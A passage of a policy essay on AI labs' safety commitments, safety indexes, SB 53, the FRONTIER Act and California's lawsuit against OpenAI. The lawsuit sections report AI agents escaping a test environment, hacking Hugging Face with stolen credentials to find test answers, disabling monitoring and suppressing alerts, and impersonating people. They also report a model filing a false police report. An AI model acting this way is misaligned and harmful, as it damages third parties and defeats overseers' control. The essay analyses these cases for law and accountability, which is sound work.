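| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
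| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The scores look more exact than they are. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to support any conclusion, and in one place in its text the institute gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28. The broad groups are more reliable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are well ahead of the other companies, and they have or share the three highest grades in nearly every area.

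The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also directly helps a company's score, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and the answers fill gaps in the public evidence. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey in this edition, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. It also had serious failures unrelated to the survey, such as Grok's reported mass production of sexual images of children, so the missing answers probably explain only part of its fall. Like any other compliance record, such a ranking needs to be read with caution because it partly reflects how much of each company's conduct is visible.

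Unlike Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute set no rule for missing evidence, and its reviewers handled it in different ways. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so the facts behind the index are easy to check. The reviewers' judgments are hard to check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can't see how far apart the reviewers were or recalculate the result with one reviewer left out.

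### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A worried panel will probably grade every company more harshly, which is a good reason to be cautious about how low the grades are but a weaker reason to doubt the ranking. The panel's views could still affect the ranking, because companies score higher on one indicator if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and on another if they support a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither indicator measures how safe a company's models are.

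The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly sided against OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex a few months earlier. The institute should have disclosed this connection next to the grades, although it does not show that Revanur graded OpenAI unfairly.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their model weights, because their customers decide which safeguards to use. This objection is fair for some indicators. For example, one indicator covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But the objection does not explain why Mistral had no published safety framework. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, and a company can write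 down its thresholds even if its models are open.

### Weakened promises

The Future of Life Institute's most important finding for compliance records is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. It reports that Anthropic, for example, replaced its promise with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

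A score for kept promises would not reflect this change, because lawfully changing a framework is not a breach. The index's reviewers can catch it because they judge the policy's content, but their finding appears only in the text. Anthropic still earned the highest grade for its safety framework, because the grade shows how the framework compares with a fixed standard, not whether it has become weaker.

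Conditional promises make sense for measures that achieve little when one company acts alone, as AI Lab Watch argues, but the condition has to be specific. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if leading companies in several countries did so together under verifiable terms. The institute points out that neither company said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without those details, nobody could show that a company had broken its promise.

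### Choosing the denominator

A score is a fraction, and the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, Firm A made ten specific promises and kept eight, while Firm B made two and kept both. Both firms are also checked against a list of twelve safety practices. Each promise covers a different practice on the list, and neither firm follows any practice beyond the promises it kept. Firm B ranks higher by share of promises kept (100% to 80%), but Firm A ranks higher by share of listed practices followed (67% to 17%).

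| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | 8 of 10 | 2 of 2 |
| Share of its own promises kept | 80% | 100% |
| Practices followed from the common list | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Share of the common list followed | 67% | 17% |

Firm B keeps a larger share of its promises, but Firm A does four times as much for safety. A headline that called either firm "the most responsible" would therefore mislead readers unless it named the measure. If Firm A withdrew the two promises it broke, its first score would rise to 100 percent, but its conduct and its second score would not change.

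An attorney general deciding whether to sue under SB 53 or deception law should look at each firm's own promises, but the individual breaches matter much more than the percentage kept. Firm A can't defend breaking two promises by pointing to the eight it kept. Firm B has broken none, so the state has nothing to sue it over, however little it does about safety.

A legislature deciding what every company should have to do needs the common list. Scores for each practice are more useful to it than scores for each company, because they show which practices most companies neglect and which at least one company has managed. Someone other than the companies should write the list. For example, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 15 researchers score company policies against 42 practices that the UK government had published, and let readers enter their own scores to see how the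 results changed. A government list isn't neutral either, but companies can't shorten it to improve their results.

A regulator deciding how far to rely on a company's own assurances should start with the share of its promises the company has kept and the number it made. Keeping eight promises out of ten is fairly good evidence of how a company behaves, but keeping two out of two is weak evidence, since a company that keeps only 70 percent of its promises would still keep both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

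To find out whether a company is cutting back its commitments, a regulator has to score successive versions of its framework against the same list of practices. Suppose Firm A's framework covered ten of the twelve practices last year and covers eight now. The drop in its score from 83 percent to 67 percent measures the cutback, even if the firm has kept every promise that remains.

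## Using a record to write better law

A prosecutor uses a compliance record to show that one company broke one rule. A legislature has a broader question: do companies keep their safety commitments without legal pressure, and if not, what kind of law would help? Critics of the industry often go straight from broken promises to a new law, but the argument has four steps, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

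1. Leading companies have broken or weakened their safety commitments.
2. Those commitments mattered for safety.
3. Companies will keep doing this unless a law stops them.
4. A particular law would stop them at an acceptable cost.

The record supports the claim about breaches. Gallagher found that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI tended to set aside commitments that conflicted with releasing a model. The record can't show how common breaches are, because the Midas Project looked for failures and did not count the releases where a company kept every promise. But so few companies build the most capable models that problems at four of them are enough to concern a legislature.

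It is harder to show that the commitments mattered. The clearest breach, xAI's release of a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonest answers, had little to do with catastrophic risk. A law holding every company to that limit would have done little for safety. Before turning a broken promise into a general legal duty, legislators should ask whether they would want every company to make that promise.

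The best evidence that companies will go on weakening their commitments comes from Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its Responsible Scaling Policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. He was defending his own company's decision to drop its promise to pause, so he had a reason to blame the competition. But Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the outcome in July 2024, 19 months before Anthropic dropped the promise. They argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments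 that cut into returns. Their argument is better evidence than Karnofsky's explanation because they made it before the event.

The choice of law depends on why companies failed to keep their word.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A company that hides a test result and a company that writes a confusing rule may both break their commitments, but the same law is unlikely to fix both problems.

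| Cause | Evidence for it | Suitable remedy | Poor remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad faith | Internal messages show that staff knew the rule applied and hid the breach | Larger penalties; protection for whistleblowers | More detailed rules, which the company may also ignore |
| Badly written rule | Careful readers disagreed about its meaning before the breach | Minimum standards for how companies write their frameworks | Larger penalties alone, because a vague rule is hard to enforce |
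| Commercial pressure | Several companies drop the same promise and point to their competitors | The same duty for every company | Stricter enforcement of each company's own promises, which costs most for the company that promised most |
| Impractical safeguard | No company manages it, including those that tried | A public revision of the rule, or more time | A fine for failing to do the impossible |

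OpenAI's disputed clause on GPT-5.3-Codex looks like a badly written rule, because a careful outside reader had found it unclear ten months earlier. Commercial pressure is a good explanation for the weakened promises to pause, because four companies retreated from similar ones. An example of an impractical safeguard would be a filter that blocks so many legitimate questions from biologists that the company switches it off.

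None of the public evidence in these cases proves bad faith. xAI published the score that showed its breach, which a company trying to hide a breach would be unlikely to do. It may have been careless or decided that the limit didn't matter. An internal auditor who compared each release with the policy would probably have caught the problem. Few companies seem to have one. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve safety frameworks a zero for internal audit involvement. They note that in other high-risk industries such checks help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

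Comparing companies is a good way to tell apart the causes of broken commitments. If one company fails at something its competitors manage, the problem is probably in that company, and enforcement may be enough. If all of them fail, the legislature has to find out whether the safeguard is impossible or only unprofitable. Engineers can help answer that, as can any company that once had the safeguard and gave it up.

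### Checks, fines and rewritten policies

Gallagher finds three gaps in the current laws. The laws set few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, provide no independent check that a company followed its framework, and do not stop a company from weakening it. Illinois will partly close the second gap when its audit requirement takes effect in 2028.

A duty to follow a framework can make independent verification more necessary. As Karnofsky described, a company that must add expensive safeguards once a model crosses a threshold is under pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. A legal fine for skipping the safeguards increases that pressure. Someone with no stake in the outcome therefore needs to check the test results as well as the company's response to them.

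Verification also makes fines more effective. If the state has a probability *p* of discovering and proving a breach, and the fine is *F*, a company that breaks the rule will pay *p* × *F* on average. The table uses invented probabilities and a 30-day breach.

| Chance that the state proves the breach | Expected fine at $1 million per violation | Expected fine at $1 million per violation per day |
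|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $100,000 | $3 million |
| 80 percent | $800,000 | $24 million |

In this example, better verification multiplies the expected fine by eight, and a daily fine multiplies it by 30. Neither change would determine whether a company goes ahead with a major release. Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion when Gallagher criticized SB 53's penalty, and a company earning that much takes in $24 million in less than half a day. A breach can hurt a company more through lost customers and staff than through fines, but only if somebody proves it, so legislators who can win only one of these reforms should probably choose verification. Verification also catches honest mistakes, which fines may not deter.

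Limits on weakening a policy are harder to design. SB 53 gives a company 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. A company could therefore remove a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. A waiting period would prevent this. For example, a weaker rule could take effect only 60 days after publication and not apply to any model already in testing. Critics would then have time to object, and the company could not weaken a rule to get a particular model released.

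The waiting period would also delay corrections to bad rules. xAI's new grading of the MASK test, which stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, was arguably an improvement, but xAI removed a firm limit at the same time. A regulator would have to decide whether the changes together weakened the policy. One solution is to apply the waiting period only to a short list of changes, such as removing or raising a threshold, and let companies make all others immediately.

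### The "trust but verify" design

SB 53 does little of this, partly because its designers wanted it to produce evidence for later laws. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a legislature may lock in rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies reveal what they know.

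The idea grew out of SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his request for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The veto led to a working group on AI policy, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows.

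SB 53 collects five main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who receives it | What a legislature could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, with reasons for material changes | The public | Which practices companies accept, and which they are giving up |
| Reports published with new models | The public | Which tests companies run and how far outsiders take part |
| Summaries of risk assessments for in-house models, normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | Whether dangers appear before release |
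| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, with an anonymized yearly summary for the public from 2027 | Which failures recur |
| Reports from employees | Attorney General and others, with a yearly summary from 2027 | Where a company's practice differs from its public account |

This is much more than any government had before, but most of it still comes from the companies themselves. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. California has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The criticism is largely right, because the state can read documents and sue, but the law doesn't provide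 for routine inspections like those of restaurants.

Singer and colleagues partly agree, since they want California to strengthen the system for evaluating and assessing models. They also count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. More detail helps if it makes a duty checkable. A framework that names the test, the score that triggers a safeguard and the person who decides is much more useful than one that describes the company's values at length. Too much detail can help attackers find weak points and force a company to revise its framework every time it improves a test. California could reduce these problems by letting companies put sensitive details in a confidential annex, as long as the public version still contains the duty.

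Singer and colleagues say that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must work out how to sort the reports. The first task can make the second harder. A broad definition of an incident brings in near misses, from which aviation regulators have learned a great deal, but it can also overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. SB 53's definition is too narrow. It counts even a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, so the state may learn about the warning signs only after the harm. A better rule would require a short notice for any serious near miss and a full report only if officials ask for one.

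California will also be slow to use what it learns. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass. New York can respond faster to the same evidence because a state office there can add requirements by rule.

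### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and now works at OpenAI, thinks SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. As Gallagher summarizes his view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should take the lead. For example, if a legislature had copied xAI's limit on dishonesty into law in August 2025, companies might now be spending time on a test that partly measured whether a model would role-play.

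Company-written rules are also easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Safety frameworks are one of four measures that appear repeatedly in American and foreign legislation, and legislators would have had much less to copy if companies had not already written such frameworks voluntarily.

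Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards but argues that companies shouldn't write their own either. Her main example is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published to satisfy SB 53. She describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. It is easy to follow, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

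Financial reporting offers a third option. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, writes the accounting rules for public companies in the United States under the oversight of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board has the technical expertise that a legislature lacks, and the companies under audit do not write the rules. Gallagher also cites a proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them.

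Both approaches have weaknesses when applied to AI. Accountants have measured income and debt for centuries, but researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an AI model could escape human control. An AI standards board would therefore have to settle scientific questions as well as write rules. It would also need experts, many of whom work for the companies or hope to. Competition among private regulators could improve their methods, but it could also reward the regulator that was easiest on its customers, unless the government revoked the licenses of lax ones.

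A legislature can avoid much of this problem by regulating the form of a promise before its level. It could require every threshold in a framework to state:

- which models and uses it covers, including use inside the company;
- which test or evidence decides whether a model has reached it;
- what the company must do then, and by when;
- who can approve an exception, and when the public will hear of it;
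- where the company will publish the result.

None of this requires legislators to know which hacking score is dangerous. This would have made most of the disputes over OpenAI, Google and xAI easier to settle, and a company would find it harder to call its own rule ambiguous after breaking it. But a company could still write a clear rule that never requires anything, so an outside body needs to set some of the levels too, starting with the dangers experts understand best.

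The standards body could start by making the best practices in companies' existing frameworks the minimum for everyone. Companies would find it hard to dismiss this minimum as the unrealistic idea of people who have never built a model. The standards body should first check that at least one company follows each practice, because a framework shows only what a company promised.

### Compliance without safety

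Zach Stein-Perlman, who has recorded several breaches, thinks tracking compliance is overrated. He worries less about clear violations than about policies so weak and vague that a company can follow them and still be unsafe. He would rather ask how well prepared a company is for dangerous AI.

The voluntary White House commitments give some support to this view. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Stein-Perlman says that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments but often implemented them weakly. OpenAI, for example, paid outsiders for finding flaws but excluded flaws in the models themselves. Stelling and colleagues suggest that safety frameworks, similarly, may work better for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. Wording that leaves companies discretion limits what a regulator can verify, and companies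 often leave important details for later.

The objection applies most strongly to using a clean record as evidence that a company is safe. If every company followed its framework next year, the legislature would not know whether SB 53 had made AI safer or had only led companies to write frameworks that are easier to follow. To find out, it would also need to measure things that companies don't define for themselves, such as how many outside testers can get past a model's safeguards.

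Still, a legislature can learn from a breach whether it can rely on companies to carry out their own plans, which a safety assessment may not show. Strong standards will achieve little if companies ignore them. Stein-Perlman's objection is a reason to assess the policies as well as keep a record of compliance.

A record meant to improve the law could also include dangerous things companies did without breaking any rule. The state needs a new rule for these cases, whereas it may only need to enforce existing law when a company breaks a binding rule. These cases are easy to leave out of a list of broken promises, although they may be the most useful ones for writing law.

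### OpenAI's change of position

One such case led OpenAI to ask California on August 21, 2026, to strengthen SB 53. A month earlier, two of the company's unreleased models had hacked Hugging Face. The attack had not triggered the law's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI had strongly opposed SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. It now wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for one kind of serious incident, behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

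Many people suspected that the request served OpenAI's own interests. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. Kimura argued that expensive monitoring could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for it. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it opposed state rules, telling Newsom in a letter that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot".

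The moat argument depends on which companies the new duties would cover. Most of SB 53 applies only to large developers, and if the new duties had the same limit, a small start-up would pay nothing. OpenAI would gain more against its large competitors. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would make companies such as Google and xAI bear similar costs. A company that has already paid for a safeguard therefore has a self-interested reason to support requiring it of everyone, but spreading the costs is also how a common duty is supposed to relieve commercial pressure.

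The business journalist Pranav Dixit gave a more cynical reading, that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found OpenAI's line about having supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the specific request. He thought it helped to hear from OpenAI that a model could be dangerous before its release, which many policymakers still found surprising.

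Legislators can judge the proposal without settling OpenAI's motives. It would close a gap, since SB 53 did not cover an attack by a model in testing if nobody was injured. But OpenAI drew the definition narrowly around the kind of incident it had just had. It would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety tests without touching another company's data. Neither change would bring in an outsider to check the monitoring. OpenAI also did not say whether it would monitor its models during training if California refused. Saying that it would have done so would have been an easy way to show that it meant what it said.

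The episode is only modest evidence that compliance records change minds. OpenAI made its request after a public attack on another company, and after the victim's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure. Years of complaints about broken promises had not led to a similar request. But people had already written down what SB 53 covered and what OpenAI had promised, so it was easy to see that the law did not cover the incident.

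### The federal bill and Amodei's proposals

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would fill several of the gaps in SB 53, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish and follow a framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
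| Minimum content | Ten topics, with no required levels | Requirements from a new Commerce Department official, due within 180 days |
| Verification | No audit | Yearly independent audit of compliance; continuing assessment of the largest developers by a licensed verifier |
| Maximum fine for breaking these duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can seek the fine | California's Attorney General | The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |

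The spending test is an improvement because a new company can spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model before it sells anything, and SB 53's main duties would not apply to it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also reports a worry that companies could arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold. Hiding a billion dollars of AI spending would be harder.

Under the bill, a yearly audit would check whether a large developer complied, as the Illinois audit will. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed verifier, which would also judge whether their safeguards are good enough. This answers much of Stein-Perlman's objection, since a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still get a bad assessment. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to refer an imminent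 catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The standard for that assessment is a problem, however, because it accepts safeguards if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure cancer could use that benefit to justify a very large risk, and there is no agreed method for weighing the two. The developer also chooses its own verifier. The bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, which might expose a lax verifier but would not remove it.

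Groups that favor regulation disagree about how good the bill is. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, US policy director at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its auditing rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Trahan and Obernolte's earlier draft protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Leaving whistleblowers out is a mistake, because auditors usually see what a company shows them, and employees know what else the auditors should ask for.

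The main dispute is about pre-emption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent verification and incident reporting. Its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States would keep their laws protecting children and their general laws, which should include those against deception. This is a better deal than the White House's March 2026 recommendation, which, Gallagher reports, was to override state AI laws without any federal requirement for frameworks or verification.

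Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal law that leaves states more room to regulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators among five principles for such a law. Anthropic already has evaluators from METR in its offices, so Amodei, like OpenAI, is asking the government to require competitors to do something his own company has begun to do. His position on the states is less convenient for Anthropic. He argues, in passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026), that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let a federal law pre-empt state law only on the specific things it already covers.

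Supporters of a single national standard are right that a company that must satisfy several sets of rules will spend time on paperwork that it could have spent on safety. But Brookings expects companies to apply California's rules nationally instead of keeping different safety practices in each state, so the extra work from the existing laws may be fairly small. Illinois is about to test mandatory audits, and New York will test detailed frameworks. Congress could copy whichever works, but not if a federal ceiling stops both experiments before they produce results. The FRONTIER Act might also have prevented California from granting at least part of OpenAI's August request, even with OpenAI and the legislature in agreement.

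## Using a record to bring an enforcement case

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Critics had been comparing OpenAI's promises with its conduct for years, but to win in court, the state must also choose a law, prove everything that law requires, and ask for something a judge has the power to order.

### From the attack to the complaint

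California's case against OpenAI grew out of the July attack on Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped an isolated testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state puts the number of AI agents at about 700, and they kept up the attack for roughly two and a half days, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

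After the attack on Hugging Face, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI might already have passed the "Critical" threshold in its own Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI had to stop developing such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The attack fits much of this description, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But it isn't clear whether Hugging Face counts as well defended, or how much of the method was new. By mid-September OpenAI had rated a later model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical, which makes the experts' claim about the July models more plausible but doesn't prove it.

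On August 4, a coalition of 15 states wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have broken both state and federal laws, such as those on data privacy and consumer protection. The states based this on "facts already in the public record", some of which came from unnamed people. For example, the letter quotes an account, attributed to four people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, of employees struggling to keep up with many tests running at once.

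A claim from an unnamed source is a good enough reason to ask questions, but it would prove little at trial, because OpenAI could object that nobody can cross-examine the source. OpenAI's own posts and system cards are much more useful, because courts generally let one side use the other's statements against it.

Officials can also get the facts slightly wrong. When announcing the letter, the Pennsylvania Attorney General said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but California alleges that the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them. The difference matters because SB 53 and most safety frameworks have separate rules for released models and models used only in-house.

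Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on September 30. His office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint followed less than seven weeks later.

### More than 80 losses of control

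According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports, so even a perfect public record would have contained only about a third of them.

The figure counts losses of control, not all of which were necessarily attacks on outside companies. Failing to disclose a loss of control is also not automatically deceptive. The state would have to show that OpenAI had a duty to disclose it, or that what the company did publish misled people.

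The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), a summary of the case on the forum LessWrong, calls this "pretty damning" if true, because OpenAI was publicly promoting transparency at the same time. OpenAI did supply the figure of 80, so it can't have refused everything. A judge could settle most of this dispute by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

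### The statements California calls misleading

In the complaint's introduction, the state describes four assurances it says OpenAI gave the public. The table lists each assurance with the state's allegation against it.

| Assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges happened | How easy it is to test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its public models during experiments | Hard, because "appropriate" is a matter of opinion |
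| It monitored its models robustly | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped | Fairly hard, because "robust" has no fixed meaning |
| It tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out | It knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed, exploitable environment | Easier, since engineers can examine the environment |
| It ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight | It learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face | Easiest, since logs should show who was watching and when |

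These are the state's paraphrases, and the case will depend on what OpenAI wrote. "We monitor our experiments" and "we monitor every experiment at all times" are different claims, though a hostile reader could summarize either as "constant oversight". The date also matters, because a description of OpenAI's monitoring in 2024 could have been true then and out of date by July 2026.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The introduction doesn't identify the policies. If they are private, breaking them deceives the public only if OpenAI had told people it followed them. Even if it hadn't, the policies could be valuable evidence. For example, a company that wrote a rule against testing dangerous models with internet access would have trouble arguing that it hadn't foreseen the danger.

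### What a deception case has to prove

An American deception case usually requires a statement or omission that is false or likely to mislead reasonable people, and that matters to them. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that members of the public were likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer believed the claim.

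Vague assurances such as "We take safety seriously" are hard to prosecute because judges treat many of them as "puffery", boasting that no sensible buyer relies on. Almost any company can find some evidence that it takes safety seriously, and no measurement would disprove the claim.

A vague claim is easier to challenge when it can be compared with a specific fact. Uber called its background checks on drivers "industry leading". The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles sued, pointing out that Uber did not take drivers' fingerprints, a step the rules for taxis required. In 2016 Uber settled for at least $10 million. Although the phrase was a boast, people could reasonably take it to mean that Uber's checks were at least as thorough as a taxi company's.

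A compliance record can do the same for "robust monitoring" by listing OpenAI's statements about what good monitoring would involve. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, for example, OpenAI admitted to inadequate monitoring, which shows that it knew of a weakness five months before the attack. But OpenAI could argue that it can't have deceived the public about a problem it had announced. The state could answer that few people read the last pages of a system card.

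Later admissions are weaker evidence. Boone reports that the state cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. The disclosure suggests the problem is continuing, which should help the state get a court order, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew when it made its earlier assurances.

The state may have the most trouble proving that the statements mattered to their audience. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework probably doesn't care how well OpenAI isolates its research computers. Hugging Face cared a great deal, but its servers would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had said nothing about safety.

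### Claims that don't depend on honesty

Perhaps for this reason, the state doesn't rely on its deception claim alone. According to Vinyas, the state also argues that developing highly capable models without matching safeguards is an unfair business practice, and that OpenAI has created a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people, as when a factory fouls a town's air. The state argues that OpenAI's agents obstructed the use of other people's property and that the company's practices endanger anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

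Neither claim requires a broken promise. The California Attorney General's office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), where it objected to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". That objection would be just as strong against a company that had openly admitted its experiments were unsafe.

Nuisance claims over dangerous products have succeeded in California. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was harmful. That paint was still on the walls, but the attack on Hugging Face is over, so California has to show a continuing danger. The 80 incidents are probably more useful for this than for proving deception.

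Vinyas reports that the state also counts the agents' trickery, including impersonation and the use of stolen credentials, among OpenAI's deceptive acts. A company should be responsible for what its software does, but consumer law was written to protect people, and entering a stolen password on a login page doesn't deceive a consumer. The state would do better to treat the stolen credentials as evidence of unfair or dangerous conduct.

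### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Pusateri also said that since the attack OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. Six days after filing the suit, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as reported in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

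Pusateri is right that OpenAI isn't the only company with this problem. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against five AI developers, cites an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But using this point as a legal defense could hurt OpenAI. If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI should have foreseen it, and the state's case depends heavily on the attack being foreseeable.

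OpenAI's improvements since July don't excuse earlier false statements. They could reduce what a judge orders, because there is less reason to order a company to do what it is already doing. The state can also cite them as precautions that OpenAI could arguably have taken sooner.

### Why SB 53 is missing from the case

The complaint's caption, which names the parties and the laws, cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. Vinyas's list of the claims also contains no breach of SB 53. So California's first big case over an AI developer's safety practices doesn't directly use the law the state passed for that purpose.

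Bonta could probably have included it. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, so the state can base a claim on a violation of another law. LawAI, for example, expects California to enforce its law on disclosing AI training data this way, because that law has no enforcement provision.

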